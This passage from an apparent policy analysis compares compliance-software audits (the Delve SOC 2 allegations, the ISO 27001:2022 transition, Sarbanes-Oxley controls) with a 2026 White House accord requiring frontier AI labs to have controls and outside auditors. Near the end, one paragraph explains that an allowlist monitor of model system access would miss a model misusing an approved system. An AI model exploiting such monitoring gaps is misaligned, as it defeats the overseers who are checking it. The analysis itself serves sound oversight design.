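Most vendors are not accounting firms, so they cannot issue the reports themselves. Some have built networks of accounting firms, which are often small and sometimes have overseas operations. DeepDelver estimates that in the six months before the post, over 99 percent of Delve's clients used one of two firms. Delve replies that clients could choose any auditor, and that other platforms also use the firms in its network.

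The prices in DeepDelver's account also raise doubts. During the sales process, Delve cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 and added certification to ISO 27001, an international security standard, and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. A director of one of the audit firms later offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000. Even at $100 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 20 hours of work across both.

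The AICPA was worried about such arrangements before the post appeared. In the February 2026 article on "fast and easy" reports, the auditor Terry O'Brien said of template reports that any five are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". In April the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* examined agreements between accountants and vendors, and warned against heavy dependence on one vendor's referrals, packages in which the vendor sets the audit fee, deadlines that ignore the auditor's judgement, and terms that make the auditor pay the vendor for access to evidence. It says accountants who can't remove a serious threat to their independence should refuse the work.

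The institute then changed its guidance for peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's firms. Under the new guidance, a firm's work fails professional standards if its SOC 2 reports have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because the firm did not adapt its work to each client. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* doesn't name Delve, but it describes much the same pattern as the allegations. Under this guidance, auditors who let Delve's templates determine their tests would have done inadequate work even if nobody intended to deceive anyone.

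A reviewer who opens a single file can easily miss this problem, because a template report looks normal on its own. Under the guidance, reviewers who see warning signs should therefore compare several engagements, often about five. If they find copies, the firm may have to revise its quality procedures or pay an outsider to review finished work. This should catch crude copying, but a firm has a review only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A high-volume firm could sign many reports between reviews.

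California would have a similar difficulty if frontier developers shared a vendor. The state receives each company's documents separately, and a copied risk assessment might look sensible until an official compared it with another lab's. SOC 2 reports are confidential, but SB 53 at least requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so anybody can compare them.

### Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance

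If the allegations are true, much of what happened at Delve was forgery, but forgery alone doesn't explain why so many buyers accepted the reports. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory that helps explain this. It comes from her work on American employment law, which she brought together in *Working Law* (2016).

In Edelman's account, laws forbid discrimination without saying exactly what an employer must do, so employers create visible structures such as written policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from one company to the next until responsible employers are expected to have them. Employers end up helping to define the law that is supposed to constrain them, because judges then begin to treat the structures as evidence of compliance, without looking closely at whether they prevent discrimination.

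Some of the best evidence comes from court decisions. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed about a thousand federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures without examining whether they worked. This supports the theory's account of acceptance, but it can't show that the structures were useless. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined that question using data on 708 private workplaces. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management, while making particular people responsible for progress did much more. Structures can therefore have real effects, especially when someone is accountable for the result.

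SOC 2 fits the theory in several ways. DeepDelver says that Delve gave each new customer a public "trust page" listing security measures before the customer had done any work, and that the writer's employer won business with it. When potential buyers sent security questionnaires, Delve's AI answered about 70 percent of the questions from the employer's policies, a figure Kaushik cites as proof that the AI worked. Those policies were unedited templates, so the answers described backup drills and a penetration test that had never taken place. Generic text written by a vendor thus entered buyers' risk files as fact.

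Some buyers only recorded that a report existed, but others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The writer's employer could not produce them honestly and lost several deals. Buyers with enough at stake still checked the evidence behind the report, so there is some reason to doubt that symbolic compliance always succeeds. Anyone relying on a lab's green dashboard could take a similar, modest precaution by asking for the evaluation report behind one of the entries and reading it.

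### Continuous tests and their limits

Vendors can fairly reply that the old method was also weak. An auditor working from screenshots sees a few settings at particular moments, and an employee can change a setting the next day. Software connected to the company's systems can pull the data directly and check every account daily. The accountants who criticise vendors also welcome this kind of checking.

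McKenzie's laptop example shows how much a sample can miss. If the company had failed to recover 5 of the 117 laptops and the auditor picked nine at random, the chance of missing all five would be

(108 × 107 × 106 × 105 × 104) ÷ (117 × 116 × 115 × 114 × 113) ≈ 0.67.

The auditor would find nothing wrong two times out of three. A tool that compared the full list of leavers with the equipment register would find all five, provided the register was accurate. If an employee marked a laptop as returned without seeing it, every daily check would still pass, whereas an auditor might ask to see the laptop.

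The Delve case is poor evidence against automated testing, because DeepDelver complains that Delve did too little of it. DeepDelver says most of the product's connections to other services were forms for uploading screenshots. Kaushik answers that DeepDelver dwells on one manual connection and ignores more than 600 automated tests. Both think real automated checks are good, but they disagree about how many Delve had.

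It would be more useful to know whether companies with SOC 2 reports, or with automated controls, suffer fewer breaches. The AICPA's articles on the quality of SOC 2 work are based on professional experience and give no breach rates. Comparing companies with and without reports would be misleading. Companies that sell to large enterprises are more likely to have a report, and they may be more attractive to attackers. Better logging would also reveal breaches that a careless company never notices. A fairer study would follow similar companies before and after they adopted the same controls, and separate those whose auditors did their own tests from the rest.

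Until such evidence exists, the case for continuous testing is strongest for settings that software can read directly, such as access to model weights. For a capability evaluation, the software would still have to accept an uploaded document, and a vendor rushing to finish could supply a template for that document too.

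## ISO 27001: moving certified companies to the 2022 edition

The move to the 2022 edition of ISO 27001, the security standard that Delve added to its discounted offer, is a rule change we can follow from start to finish. The new edition replaced the 2013 one in October 2022, and every certified company had three years to switch. Some kept their controls in compliance software and some did not, so the move gives some idea of whether such tools slow a change or speed it up. The tools don't seem to have delayed many companies. The bigger danger was that a tool could show the move as finished before the company's security had caught up.

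### What the certificate covers

ISO 27001 sets out how to run an information security management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to handle its security risks. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Tokyo CyberSecurity HandBook 2025* (2025) explains that a company must meet all the requirements, which are in clauses 4 to 10. The requirements include assessing risks, choosing controls to deal with them, carrying out internal audits and having senior managers review the results.

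Annex A is a list of reference controls. A company chooses its own controls, then compares them with the annex to check that it hasn't overlooked one it needs. It also writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for leaving out any annex controls. According to the SecAware blog's *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 27001* (2022), a company could even declare that none of the annex controls applied, if it could convince its auditors that it had considered them all and had good alternatives.

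A compliance tool can easily reverse this order by starting with the annex and turning each control into a task. A company might then start masking personal data because the dashboard marks that control as incomplete, without asking whether it has a risk that masking would reduce. Hyperproof's *How to Upgrade Your Security Program from ISO 27001:2013 to ISO 27001:2022* tells readers they will need most or all of the annex's controls, except any that are not applicable. That is probably true of most companies, but the standard requires each company to determine which controls it needs through its risk assessment.

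Certifiers, not the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), audit companies and certify them. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, and in 2022 the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) coordinated the accreditation bodies. A new edition had to pass through all these layers before a company could get a certificate for it.

### What changed in 2022

The annex shrank from 114 controls in 14 groups to 93 in four: organisational, people, physical and technological. The IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) lists 11 new controls, 24 that merge older ones, and 58 that ISO updated. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the 24 merged controls replaced 56 old ones. Since 56 + 58 = 114, every old control appears to have a successor. BSI, the British standards body, says in *What's new about ISO/IEC 27002:2022?*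 that some controls disappeared because they no longer reflected best practice, but that conflicts with these figures.

The mandatory clauses changed less than the annex. A company must now plan changes to its management system and decide which demands from customers, regulators and other interested parties the system will address. These additions are short, but they apply to every certified company, and a tool that converted only the annex would miss them.

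The IAF thought that the impact on certified companies "need not be significant", but it still gave them three years to move to the 2022 edition. It set earlier deadlines for certification bodies and the accreditation bodies that oversee them.

| Deadline | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2023 | Accreditation bodies are ready to assess certifiers against the new edition |
| 31 October 2023 | Accreditation bodies finish moving certifiers to it |
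| 30 April 2024 | Certifiers start using only the new edition for first certificates and renewals |
| 31 October 2025 | Certified companies finish moving, and any remaining 2013 certificates expire |

Even the timetable changed. In January 2023 Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, announced in its *Circolare tecnica DC N° 04/2023* (2023) that all new certificates would have to use the 2022 edition from 1 November 2023. By March the IAF had issued revised rules, and Accredia's *Circolare tecnica DC N° 15/2023* (2023) gave 30 April 2024 instead, so a tool that had stored the January date would have been wrong within two months.

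### The migration inside a tool

The vendor first loads the new control set next to the old one. According to Vanta's *Migrate from ISO 27001:2013 to ISO 27001:2022*, the customer opens a page of frameworks, finds a banner announcing the new edition and clicks "Migrate now".

The tool then applies a crosswalk, a table that maps the controls of one edition to those of the other. Vendors could base theirs on an annex to ISO 27002, the companion standard that gives guidance on each control. The annex shows how the standard's 2022 controls correspond to the 2013 ones, as EY's *What does the updated ISO 27002:2022 mean for you?* notes.

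The tool can use the crosswalk to copy owners, evidence and test results from each old control to its successor. It flags any new control that has no evidence. A more thorough tool would also flag controls whose wording had changed, since the old evidence might no longer be enough.

Finally, the IAF's rules require an auditor to review the company's gap analysis, its updated Statement of Applicability and, where relevant, its risk treatment plan. The auditor must also check that the new or changed controls the company has chosen work in practice, and may not rely on documents alone. This adds at least half a day to a renewal audit, or at least a full day if the company moves to the 2022 edition at another time.

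Vendors have made this sound easier than it is. On a help page, Vanta answers "Yes" to whether a company that uses Vanta's updated documents will still be certified. Good documents help, but an auditor could still refuse certification if the company didn't do what the documents described. The same page lists 12 new controls, while the IAF counts 11. The extra one, identity management, has a predecessor in the old rules on registering users. A customer who believed the list might redo work that was already good enough, which is a less serious mistake than treating a new control as an old one.

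### A merged control and a new one

The 2013 edition had separate controls for recording events, protecting logs from tampering, and logging what system administrators do. The 2022 edition combines them into a single control, which requires a company to produce, store, protect and analyse logs. A crosswalk between the editions saves work here, because the company can put the evidence in one folder and give it one owner.

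Suppose, though, that the company had passed the first and last of the old controls but failed the one on tampering, because any engineer could delete the logs. If the crosswalk marks the new control as passed when any of the old controls has a pass, the failure no longer shows. If it requires all three to have passed, the failure carries over. The customer may never see which rule the crosswalk uses.

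Even three passes would not show that a company meets the new control, because the old edition required regular review of the logs and the new one requires analysis. A manager's monthly note that somebody had looked at the logs might have satisfied a lenient auditor before 2022, but it doesn't show that anyone searched them for signs of an attack. The new control also no longer mentions administrators specifically, so a tool whose questions came only from the new text could omit questions about them, even though they are the people best placed to hide their actions.

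Anthropic's split of its AI research threshold caused the reverse problem, because one old result had to serve two new records.

One of the 11 new controls requires a company to have processes for acquiring, using, managing and leaving cloud services. It has no predecessor, so a correct crosswalk leaves it blank. But the 2013 edition had controls on suppliers, which include cloud providers. A compliance software vendor that wanted customers to see quick progress could link those controls to the new one. A company with a signed contract and an annual supplier review would then start with the new control marked green, even if it didn't know how to get its data out of a bankrupt provider.

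The contract is still useful evidence, and the company shouldn't have to upload it again. The tool could attach it to the new control without giving the control a status. This would require the crosswalk to record how two controls are related, such as whether the new one is broader, and not just that they are related.

### How many companies moved in time

Nobody seems to have published the share of certificates that moved to the 2022 edition by the deadline. ISO (2025) counted 96,709 valid ISO 27001 certificates for 2024, covering 179,877 sites, but combined the two editions. Comparing that total with earlier years doesn't help much either, because ISO had switched from figures that certifiers volunteered to data from an IAF database (Bright Defense, *ISO 27001*, 2026).

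Figures from Japan provide a rough check. The accreditation body ISMS-AC (2026) reports that the number of organisations certified under its scheme rose from 8,052 in March 2025 to 8,470 in March 2026, a period that includes the transition deadline. The increase of 418 was larger than the previous year's 327.

These are net figures, so newcomers could have offset some losses. But if a tenth of the 8,052 had lost their certificates, about 1,220 newcomers would have had to join that year to produce the same total, and the scheme's net growth has never exceeded 731 in a year. A mass failure in Japan therefore looks unlikely, though the figures don't show which companies moved early, moved in a panic, or used software.

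### What held companies up

Some of the early delay came from the certifiers, who couldn't certify anyone to the new edition until an accreditation body had approved them. In its *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, UKAS asked British certifiers to submit their gap analyses by the end of March 2023. When the British Assessment Bureau got its approval, it addressed the news to companies that had put off certification so they could start with the new edition.

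Later, companies had trouble finding auditors. At seminars in July 2023, a speaker warned Japanese companies against waiting for the standard's Japanese edition, because certifiers might not have enough auditors left. According to JIPDEC's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022への移行に関するセミナー* (2023) ("Seminar on the transition to ISO/IEC 27001:2022"), the audit had to end about a month before the deadline to leave time for issuing the certificate. BSI offered to help companies that were struggling to get audit dates from their own certifier. In the last weeks before the deadline, SGS's *Last chance to transition to ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2025) told companies that might miss it not to panic, and offered to help shorten the gap between a lapsed certificate and a new one.

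The shortage probably came from companies all booking at the end, because the total amount of extra auditing was modest. If all 96,709 certificates had needed a separate one-day audit, the minimum would have been about 97,000 auditor days, or 440 auditors working for a year of 220 days. The true minimum was lower, because some companies had started on the new edition and others moved to it at renewal. The work was also spread over two years and the whole world.

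Cost was also a factor. A-LIGN's *ISO 27001 Transition* advises companies to budget for the costs early, but gives no figures for how many had to wait for funds.

Working out what a new requirement meant could also take longer than adding a field for it to a database. In February 2024, ISO added climate change to all its management system standards, including ISO 27001. Most of the questions at a Japanese security association's seminar that year were about the addition, according to JNSA (2025), because neither certifiers nor companies had examples to follow.

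Software appears to have been ready in time. The screenshots in Vanta's migration guide have file names dated 17 October 2023, so its tool could handle the move by then, two weeks before the deadline for certifiers to move and two years before the deadline for companies. Slower vendors may have delayed some of their customers, but a company that kept its controls in a spreadsheet would also have had to wait for an auditor.

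Most of this evidence is advice from certifiers, who want customers to book early. It identifies plausible causes of delay but doesn't measure them. A better study would compare companies with the same certifier and renewal date, some using compliance software and some not, and record both when each was ready for its audit and when the audit took place.

There is no clear sign either that compliance software has deterred ISO from revising the standard. ISO published editions in 2005, 2013 and 2022, so the gap grew only from eight years to nine as compliance tools spread. Two gaps are too few to prove much, and a frontier developer would have to pay both to revise its framework and to reconfigure its software, while the ISO committee doesn't pay to reconfigure its users' software.

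Anthropic went from the first version of its policy to the ninth in less time than certified companies had to adopt one new edition. Global ACI (2026), the IAF's successor, has since published a timetable for moving to a new edition of ISO's quality standard. The timetable's reference number contains a date in September 2029, again about three years away. Compliance software that can keep up with that schedule may still be far too slow for a policy that changes every few weeks.

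### Certificates without changed practice

Moving to a new edition on time is worth little if the company follows neither edition. Tokyo's handbook warns that documents become an empty formality once producing them becomes the goal, and says they should describe what the company actually does.

Researchers have studied this mostly in companies certified to ISO's quality and environmental standards. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor, in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), surveyed firms in China that held ISO 9000 quality certificates. Some followed the standard in substance and others mainly for show. Firms complied more fully when customers cared about the standard, monitored compliance and seemed likely to punish lapses.

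For *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), Olivier Boiral carried out case studies of nine Canadian organisations certified to the environmental standard. He found that much of the adoption was ceremonial and only loosely connected to daily work. The cases can show how this happens, but nine are too few to estimate how common it is.

Other evidence is more favorable to certification. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with those that didn't, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and payrolls grew faster. Matching can't fully rule out that better-run companies were more likely to seek certification, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that certification is only paperwork.

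All three studies predate the spread of automated compliance platforms, so software can't be the original cause of hollow certification. It could make the problem worse by making paperwork easier to produce. In a poll reported in SC Media's *UK cybersecurity managers question speed-focused certification programs* (2026), 87 percent of British cybersecurity managers doubted the credibility of programmes that emphasise speed. The poll measures only opinion, and IO, the company behind it, sells compliance software.

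The Chinese survey seems the most relevant to frontier AI because it links the quality of compliance to how closely outsiders examine it. If regulators and customers ask only whether a lab has a certificate or a green dashboard, the lab has less reason to do more than obtain one.

### ISO 42001 in the same tools

ISO published ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, in December 2023. It follows the structure of ISO 27001, according to ISMS-AC, and its annex has 38 controls under 10 objectives. Vanta and other vendors sell it as another module in the tools that already handle security.

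Crosswalks let them do so with little extra work. The Secure Controls Framework's *What is the SCF's mapping to ISO 27001:2022?* describes a common catalogue of controls that lets a company show compliance with several standards "without duplicating control implementations". This is sensible for the parts that ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 share, because one internal audit programme and one process for approving documents can cover both.

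Risk assessment is harder to share between the two standards. Under ISO 27001, a company considers what could happen to its information, but for ISO 42001 it must also assess what its AI systems could do to individuals and society. A tool that copied "risk assessment: complete" from ISO 27001 to ISO 42001 would repeat the cloud mistake on a larger scale.

A lab might be tempted to extend the crosswalk to its frontier safety framework. Many of the entries would look plausible.

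| Frontier framework | Closest match in ISO 42001 | What the match would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a model has reached a dangerous capability | Define and document how to verify and validate AI systems | The threshold itself, and how hard the testers tried to draw the capability out |
| Apply stronger safeguards when it has | Treat the risks that the company has identified | A commitment, made in advance, about what triggers which safeguard |
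| Hold back a model if the danger can't be ruled out | Set requirements to meet before deployment | Who bears the burden of proof, and any danger before deployment |

ISO 42001 is general because it has to suit companies that only use AI as well as those that develop it. A retailer with a customer service chatbot can hold the same certificate as a frontier lab. The certificate shows that an auditor found a working system for managing AI risks, but the company largely decides how much risk to accept.

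Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO 42001 certification. It has since revised its Responsible Scaling Policy seven times, while the 2023 edition of the ISO standard has stayed in force. If a compliance tool had linked the policy's evaluations to the ISO control on verification and validation, it could have kept marking that control as met through all seven revisions, including the one that replaced most of the commitments triggered by thresholds.

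## Sarbanes-Oxley controls: what happened when the audit rules were relaxed

ISO asked certified companies to add controls in 2022, whereas American accounting regulators told auditors in 2007 to stop testing controls that mattered little to the accuracy of a company's accounts. By then, companies had spent about three years documenting those controls and proving that they worked. Many companies cut their testing within a year, although most kept the paperwork. If recorded rules were hard to change, the old tests should have survived. Auditors did more testing again a few years later, mainly because government inspectors had criticised their work.

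### What section 404 requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep serious errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess those procedures every year and publish the result, and section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to give an opinion on them as well. Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares were mostly exempt from the auditor requirement, and Congress made that exemption permanent in 2010.

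The result is close to pass or fail. A company must report its controls as ineffective if managers or auditors find even one "material weakness", a gap that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for these audits and inspects the firms that do them. Chief executives and chief financial officers must personally certify their company's reports, and can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false one.

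### From a matrix to a control library

Companies usually organise this work in a risk and control matrix. A manufacturer worried about paying for steel that never arrived might have a clerk compare each invoice with the order and the warehouse's receipt before paying. That check is a control, and its row in the matrix lists the account affected, the risk, the control's owner, how often it runs and how somebody tests it, perhaps by checking 25 payments for the matching documents.

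In the early years, companies often kept all of this in a spreadsheet. Vendors turned each row into a record in a control library, like the ones now sold for SOC 2.

Other software carries out or monitors the control itself. A business system from Oracle or SAP can block payment of an invoice until the three documents match. Monitoring tools, some built into those systems and some sold separately, can flag an invalid transaction and halt its processing, according to FEI Daily's *The ABCs of Internal Controls Monitoring*.

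These two kinds of software should respond differently when a rule is relaxed. Dropping a test from a control library can be as simple as changing "test this year" from yes to no. A check inside the payment system takes more work to remove, because other procedures may depend on it. According to Strategic Finance's *The External Auditing View from Outside*, fully computerised monitoring is complex and costly to install, needs specialists, has to be reconfigured when the underlying systems are updated, and can test only automated controls.

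Most companies did not have such advanced tools when the rules changed. *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Monitoring Technology Implementation* (Gonzalez, Sharma and Galletta, 2012) cites surveys that accounting firms published between 2006 and 2011. Only 5 to 15 percent of the firms' clients had a fully working system for continuous auditing, and another 15 to 35 percent had part of one. The 2007 change is therefore a better test of whether documented controls are hard to drop than of whether automated controls are.

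### What the regulators changed in 2007

The PCAOB's first standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2, applied from late 2004. It required auditors to judge both the controls and how managers had assessed them. Companies complained that auditors worked through long lists of minor procedures. EBSCO quotes a chief accounting officer at General Motors, who said the real cost was having people who should have been running the business "focused on complying with the details of the rules".

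Auditing Standard No. 5 replaced Auditing Standard No. 2 for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. An auditor now starts with the accounts as a whole and asks where a serious error is most likely. The auditor next looks at controls that cover the whole company, such as oversight by the board's audit committee, and only then chooses individual controls to test. If one control deals with a risk, the auditor doesn't need to test others that do the same job.

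The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, issued similar guidance for managers. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2009), both changes were meant to cut costs by letting people focus on the controls needed to prevent material errors.

At the steel buyer, an auditor might decide that matching the three documents and restricting who can add a new supplier are enough. The company could then stop testing whether a supervisor initials a stack of invoices every month. The supervisor might keep initialling them, because the new standard reduced what had to be tested but did not tell companies which controls to run.

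### What companies cut and what they kept

SEC economists surveyed finance executives in December 2008 and January 2009, and about 35 percent of the companies they approached replied. The table shows the results for companies subject to both parts of section 404 (SEC, 2009).

| Cost of complying with section 404 | Year before the change | Year after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | 19% |
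| Median total | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | 13% |
| Mean audit fees for controls | $821,000 | $652,000 | 21% |
| Mean fees to outside vendors | $438,000 | $311,000 | 29% |

Without the two kinds of fees, the mean total fell 15 percent, from about $1.61 million before the change to $1.37 million after it. Most of this remainder is the cost of the company's own staff time. Companies seem to have cut outside bills faster than their own work, although the staff costs are rough because executives estimated the hours and the economists assumed a rate of $121 an hour.

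The economists also asked what managers did differently. Of the 860 companies that answered the question about control tests, 49 percent tested fewer controls than before and 19 percent tested more. Many of the companies that tested more were small ones assessing their controls for the first time.

Documentation changed much less. Only 13 percent of companies reduced it, while 26 percent increased it. Even among the largest companies, which cut testing the most, documentation barely changed. Yet the share of their effort spent on documenting controls fell from 15.1 percent before the change to 12.6 percent after it. That makes sense if they kept the old records and updated them only when something changed, as the SEC had advised.

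Keeping an unused record takes little effort and may help if the risk returns. But once nobody tests a control, its entry can go on describing a procedure that staff have abandoned. A compliance tool would need to distinguish controls that staff still perform but no longer test from those they no longer perform.

### Was it the new standard or practice?

Costs might have fallen anyway, because companies get better at an annual task with practice. The most useful comparison in the SEC study is between companies that reached their second year of audited controls before the 2007 change and companies that reached it afterward. The later group paid significantly less. The groups were made up of different companies, but they had the same amount of experience, so learning alone can't easily explain the gap. Companies in their first year did not save a statistically significant amount, probably because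 they still had to document their controls from scratch.

SEC staff also interviewed partners at twelve audit firms. Many said a first audit under the new standard took notably less work than one under the old. But some thought experience mattered more than the reform, and others said they had already adopted parts of the new approach before the regulators published it. If so, the old standard had not completely frozen audit practice.

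The survey's timing is another reason for caution, because executives answered it during a financial crisis, when many companies were looking for costs to cut.

Academic evidence suggests that auditors changed their focus. In *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing* (2010), Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon found that audit fees became more closely aligned with a client's risk of fraud after the new standard replaced the old one. This would not have happened if auditors had merely billed every client for fewer hours.

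In 2011 the SEC's accounting staff studied companies with between $75 million and $250 million of shares in public hands. Cooley's *SEC study of SOX 404b* reports that the staff concluded the 2007 reforms had reduced the burden on these companies too. But they advised against exempting them from the auditor's review. They found no specific evidence that the savings "would justify the loss of investor protections", according to Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011).

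The savings don't appear to have reduced confidence much either. SEC staff interviewed 30 investors, lenders, analysts and credit raters in 2009, and most saw no substantial change in the benefits of section 404. A few thought the benefits had shrunk since companies first took what they called a "fresh look" at their controls. Their view is a small piece of evidence about checkbox compliance, because a company learns a lot the first time it writes its controls down and probably less each time it confirms them.

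### Why old tests survive

Nearly a third of the companies reported little or no change in the number of controls they tested. Some may already have had short lists. Others kept tests they no longer needed, possibly because of their software or for other reasons.

Personal blame is a strong one. Suppose a test takes 20 hours a year, which at the SEC's assumed rate costs $2,420. If a missed weakness would cost the company $1 million, dropping the test makes financial sense as long as the chance that it prevents such a loss is below

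2,420 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.24 percent a year.

Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. A manager who drops the test saves the company a small amount but could be blamed for a large loss, so keeping it is safer for the manager. The same would be true with a paper checklist, but software would make keeping the test even easier by generating the same tasks every year until somebody turns them off.

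The share of companies that organised their assessment "a great deal" around letting the auditor rely on it rose from about 50 percent before the reform to 60 percent after it. This was one of the reform's aims, because it avoids doing the same work twice. As a result, a manager who wants to drop a test may first ask whether the auditor relies on it.

Auditors, in turn, have to satisfy the PCAOB's inspectors. In *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012), the PCAOB reported on 309 audits that covered both accounts and controls. In 46 of them (15 percent), the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion on the controls, and in 39 of those 46 it also lacked enough for its opinion on the accounts. The following year the PCAOB published an alert telling auditors where their testing of controls fell short. Auditing Standard No. 5 was still in force,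 but firms now had good reason to test more than they had in 2008. *Data Analytics and Financial Compliance* (2016) describes auditors as still under pressure to produce work that would pass inspection.

The inspections seem to have done some good. DeFond and Lennox, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), found that after inspectors had criticised a firm more often, it issued more adverse opinions on controls to the clients that deserved them, those whose accounts turned out to contain errors. Some of the testing that auditors had dropped after 2007 was therefore probably worth having, although audit fees rose as well.

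There is little direct evidence on whether software slowed companies down. The SEC economists did not ask whether companies kept their matrices in spreadsheets or in dedicated tools, so their survey cannot be used to compare how quickly the two groups dropped tests. Even if software did slow companies down, about half of them still tested fewer controls within a year. Testing later increased because inspectors changed how they applied the same written standard, and a tool that tracked only the standard's text would have missed that change.

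### Companies that bought monitoring software

Companies that monitor their controls with software seem to do better in section 404 audits. Adi Masli and colleagues, in *Examining the Potential Benefits of Internal Control Monitoring Technology* (2010), compared companies that installed such technology in the years after the Act with companies that did not. The adopters were less likely to have material weaknesses, and their audit fees and the time their auditors took to finish rose less.

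John Morris found something similar for enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, the large systems that run purchasing, sales and accounting from one database. *The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems on the Effectiveness of Internal Controls over Financial Reporting* (2011) compares companies that installed ERP systems between 1994 and 2003 with a matched group without them. The companies with ERP systems were less likely to report weaknesses, both in controls on particular accounts and in company-wide controls.

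Companies with good managers may buy better software and also run better controls, so some of the effect could come from the managers. This problem is slightly smaller for Morris's evidence, because many of the companies chose their systems before Congress passed the Act and so can't have bought them to prepare for section 404. They may still have been better run. A company might also detect fewer weaknesses because its software checks only what it was set up to check, although outside auditors would probably find some of the rest.

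The Wisconsin School of Business describes a study suggesting that continuous auditing improves auditors' decisions and compliance with controls, but may compromise the auditors' objectivity.

None of this research directly tests whether software freezes the rules it encodes. Masli and Morris measured whether software helped companies meet the rules as they stood, and a tool could do that very well while making the next change slower. Their results weaken the case for frontier developers avoiding compliance software altogether. If a lab gave up automated checks on who can access its model weights in order to keep its framework flexible, it would probably lose a real benefit.

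### The White House accord

AI companies are about to build a system that resembles the one section 404 requires. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its frontier models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

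| | Sarbanes-Oxley | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the controls | Accurate accounts | Models that stay safe during training and use |
| Who checks from inside | Management | A dedicated internal team |
| Who checks from outside | An accounting firm registered with the PCAOB | An auditor or evaluator with no set qualifications |
| Who writes the auditor's standard | The PCAOB | Nobody yet, though the companies plan to agree on best practices |
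| Who inspects the auditor | The PCAOB | Nobody |
| What happens if the company fails | It must publish the weakness, and its executives face legal penalties for false reports | No announced penalty |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

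The companies set dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

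The AI companies have four months between signing the accord and having minimum standards in place, and an auditor hired on the last permitted day would have one month to comment on those standards. Section 404 started much more slowly. The SEC adopted its rules in May 2003, and the first audits covered financial years ending about a year and a half later. Even so, the first auditing standard needed replacing after three years.

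Under such a deadline, a lab could easily adapt a control list it already has for security or financial reporting and load it into the same software. The auditor's tests would then follow that first version. Experience after 2007 suggests that companies keep their documentation long after they cut their testing.

Some commitments would also change meaning when an engineer encoded them. The White House said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Software can't test for "unexpected", so an engineer would probably program it to raise an alert when a model accessed anything outside a list of approved systems. A model that misused an approved system wouldn't trigger an alert. Staff would have to add an entry for every new tool they gave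 a model, and after enough false alarms somebody might approve whole categories at once.

### Who may audit an AI lab

The accord does not define who is qualified to do the outside assessment or what independence requires. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could meet the same commitment through audits of very different quality. She asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and an independent review of the assessors' work. An auditor at A-LIGN, another such firm, also calls for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that they would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

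Both firms would gain if the rules favoured businesses like theirs. Their argument is still good, as SOC 2's problems with auditor independence suggest. Sarbanes-Oxley addressed one of Desai's examples by banning accounting firms from designing a client's financial systems and then auditing them. Under the accord, a firm could help a lab write its January standards and later assess whether the lab meets them.

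In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that there is no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. A conventional auditing firm would struggle to meet that requirement. Desai largely agrees, writing that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything.

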